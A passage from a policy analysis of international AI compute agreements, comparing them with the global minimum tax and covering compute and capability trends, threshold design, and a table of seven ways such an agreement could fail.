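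Capabilities are rising as well. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. If the trend continued and an AI compute agreement followed the minimum tax's timeline, the record would rise by about 65 points between the mandate and the first laws, including about 32 after the deal. Officials who started work in January 2027 with today's best models in mind would be regulating models that score around 240 by the time of the first laws.

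Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, which would mean a 37-fold increase in 27 months. That trend may slow because training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost more than $170 billion by September 2031. Even so, a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build, so a company could start one on the day of the deal and finish it before the rules applied.

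### Why a compute threshold ages faster than a revenue threshold

At 2 percent annual inflation, the tax threshold of 750 million euros would lose about 4 percent of its real value in 27 months, which is small enough for governments to ignore. But they would soon have reasons both to raise a compute threshold and to lower it.

The reason to raise the threshold is that developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and two of those with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects a median of 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one by the end of 2028. A regulator staffed to study a few frontier models could have far too many to study properly.

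Governments would have reason to lower the threshold over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A model trained just below the threshold in 2031 could be more dangerous than one trained just above it in 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly improvement at 2- to 6-fold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The table shows how far governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations over 27 months to keep blocking the same capability. The last column shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored site, would take to reach the new limit at full speed.

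| Yearly improvement | Limit after 27 months | Time for 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2-fold | 2.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3-fold | 8.4 × 10²² | 2 months |
| 6-fold | 1.8 × 10²² | 13 days |
| 60-fold | 10²⁰ | Under 2 hours |

At the fastest rate, a lower limit would be almost impossible to enforce, because so many people could break it with unmonitored chips. Barnett expects compute rules to become infeasible if algorithms improve so much that a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

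The rate at which capability improves for a fixed amount of training compute is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from growing compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer (a new type of neural network) and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. If that is right, small training runs have improved less than the headline rates suggest, and a low compute limit would stay effective for longer. A compute limit might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective.

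### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Governments could define the reporting threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that through 2028, 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, so regulators would have a fairly steady amount of work. This approach requires knowing how large that run was, but Ansari finds that governments with compute thresholds still have no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report.

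A relative threshold would not work for a limit on training, because each new record would raise the limit for everyone. An agreement that both required reports and limited training would therefore need two thresholds. For the training limit, governments could agree on a threshold that falls every year unless members vote to stop it. The payroll and asset exclusion in the minimum tax already shrinks on a fixed schedule, without a new vote. If a limit of 10²⁴ operations fell 3-fold a year from June 2029, it would reach 8.4 × 10²² by September 2031. A country that disliked the cuts would have to persuade others to stop them, whereas it could block any cut alone if the limit were fixed and lowering it required consensus.

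A schedule can't anticipate every change in algorithms, so someone should be able to correct it. In the EU, the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests of models' capabilities to set the threshold. Scher and colleagues would let a small number of governments amend their proposed agreement, so that changes could happen quickly.

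Members also need to know when a limit could be relaxed. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set out the conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify what has to happen before AI development can safely continue. A fixed period has a clear end, but developers who expected the limit to end might use the time to prepare for very large training runs.

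### Seven ways to fail

Most of the ways an AI agreement could fail have a precedent in the minimum tax. The AI examples, early signs and remedies in the table are inferences from that precedent.

| Failure | Tax precedent | AI form | Early sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature without law | China and India signed in 2021 but have not legislated | A government endorses a limit and never applies it to its own developers | No draft law a year after the deal | Give access to chips or shared reports only after the law takes effect |
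| Exemption of the largest member | American groups escape two of the three collecting rules | American developers answer only to American rules | Talks turn to whether one country's existing rules are "equivalent" | Write a strict test of equivalence before anyone applies for it |
| Retaliation | Section 899 and tariffs over digital taxes | Tariffs or lost chip supplies for countries that fine foreign developers | Trade officials open investigations | Agree on a joint response in advance |
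| Permanent "temporary" relief | Temporary safe harbours gained lasting successors | A grace period for existing data centres or military projects never ends | Requests for more time before the first deadline | End the relief automatically unless members vote to renew it |
| Rival venues | The OECD and the United Nations both hold tax talks | American and Chinese coalitions write incompatible rules | Two reporting forms for the same model | Agree on one form that both coalitions can use |
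| Competition moves to what is unregulated | Countries replaced low rates with refundable credits | Developers turn to better algorithms or let finished models compute for longer | Capabilities rise while reported training compute stays flat | Monitor all large uses of compute and test capabilities |
| Technology overtakes the threshold | No close precedent, since inflation is slow | A model trained below the limit matches banned models | Small models catch up with older large ones | Lower the limit on a schedule |

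The most likely threats to an AI reporting agreement are an exemption for the largest member and rival venues, because the United States and China could each build a system that leaves out the other's leading models. Revenue sharing is more vulnerable to retaliation and to countries signing without passing the necessary laws. A compute limit could fail in any of the seven ways, but the last two are the most dangerous because they can make it fail even if every government keeps its promises.

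They would also be the hardest to repair. Governments can pass a missing law or withdraw an exemption years later, but they can't make researchers unlearn a better algorithm. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write its draft treaty, rates 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers a refusal to accept verification, weak enforcement and the political influence of AI companies reversible, but considers continued algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

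If governments reach a compute agreement only after a dangerous model exists, they will need a different kind of agreement, because a ban on large training runs would no longer contain the model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have to monitor small clusters as well. They might never be able to confirm that a developer had deleted every copy, because the largest freely downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The estimated time ranges for a compute agreement assume that limiting large training runs is still enough, so they are probably too short for an agreement made after a dangerous model exists.

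Some of the remedies also conflict. If the United States and China could change a threshold by themselves, they could keep it current, but countries without a vote would have more reason to join a rival venue. Exemptions that expired every few years would give the largest member a regular opportunity to threaten to leave. A promise to respond jointly to retaliation helps only if governments keep it when their own exports are at risk, which the other G7 members were unwilling to do in 2025.
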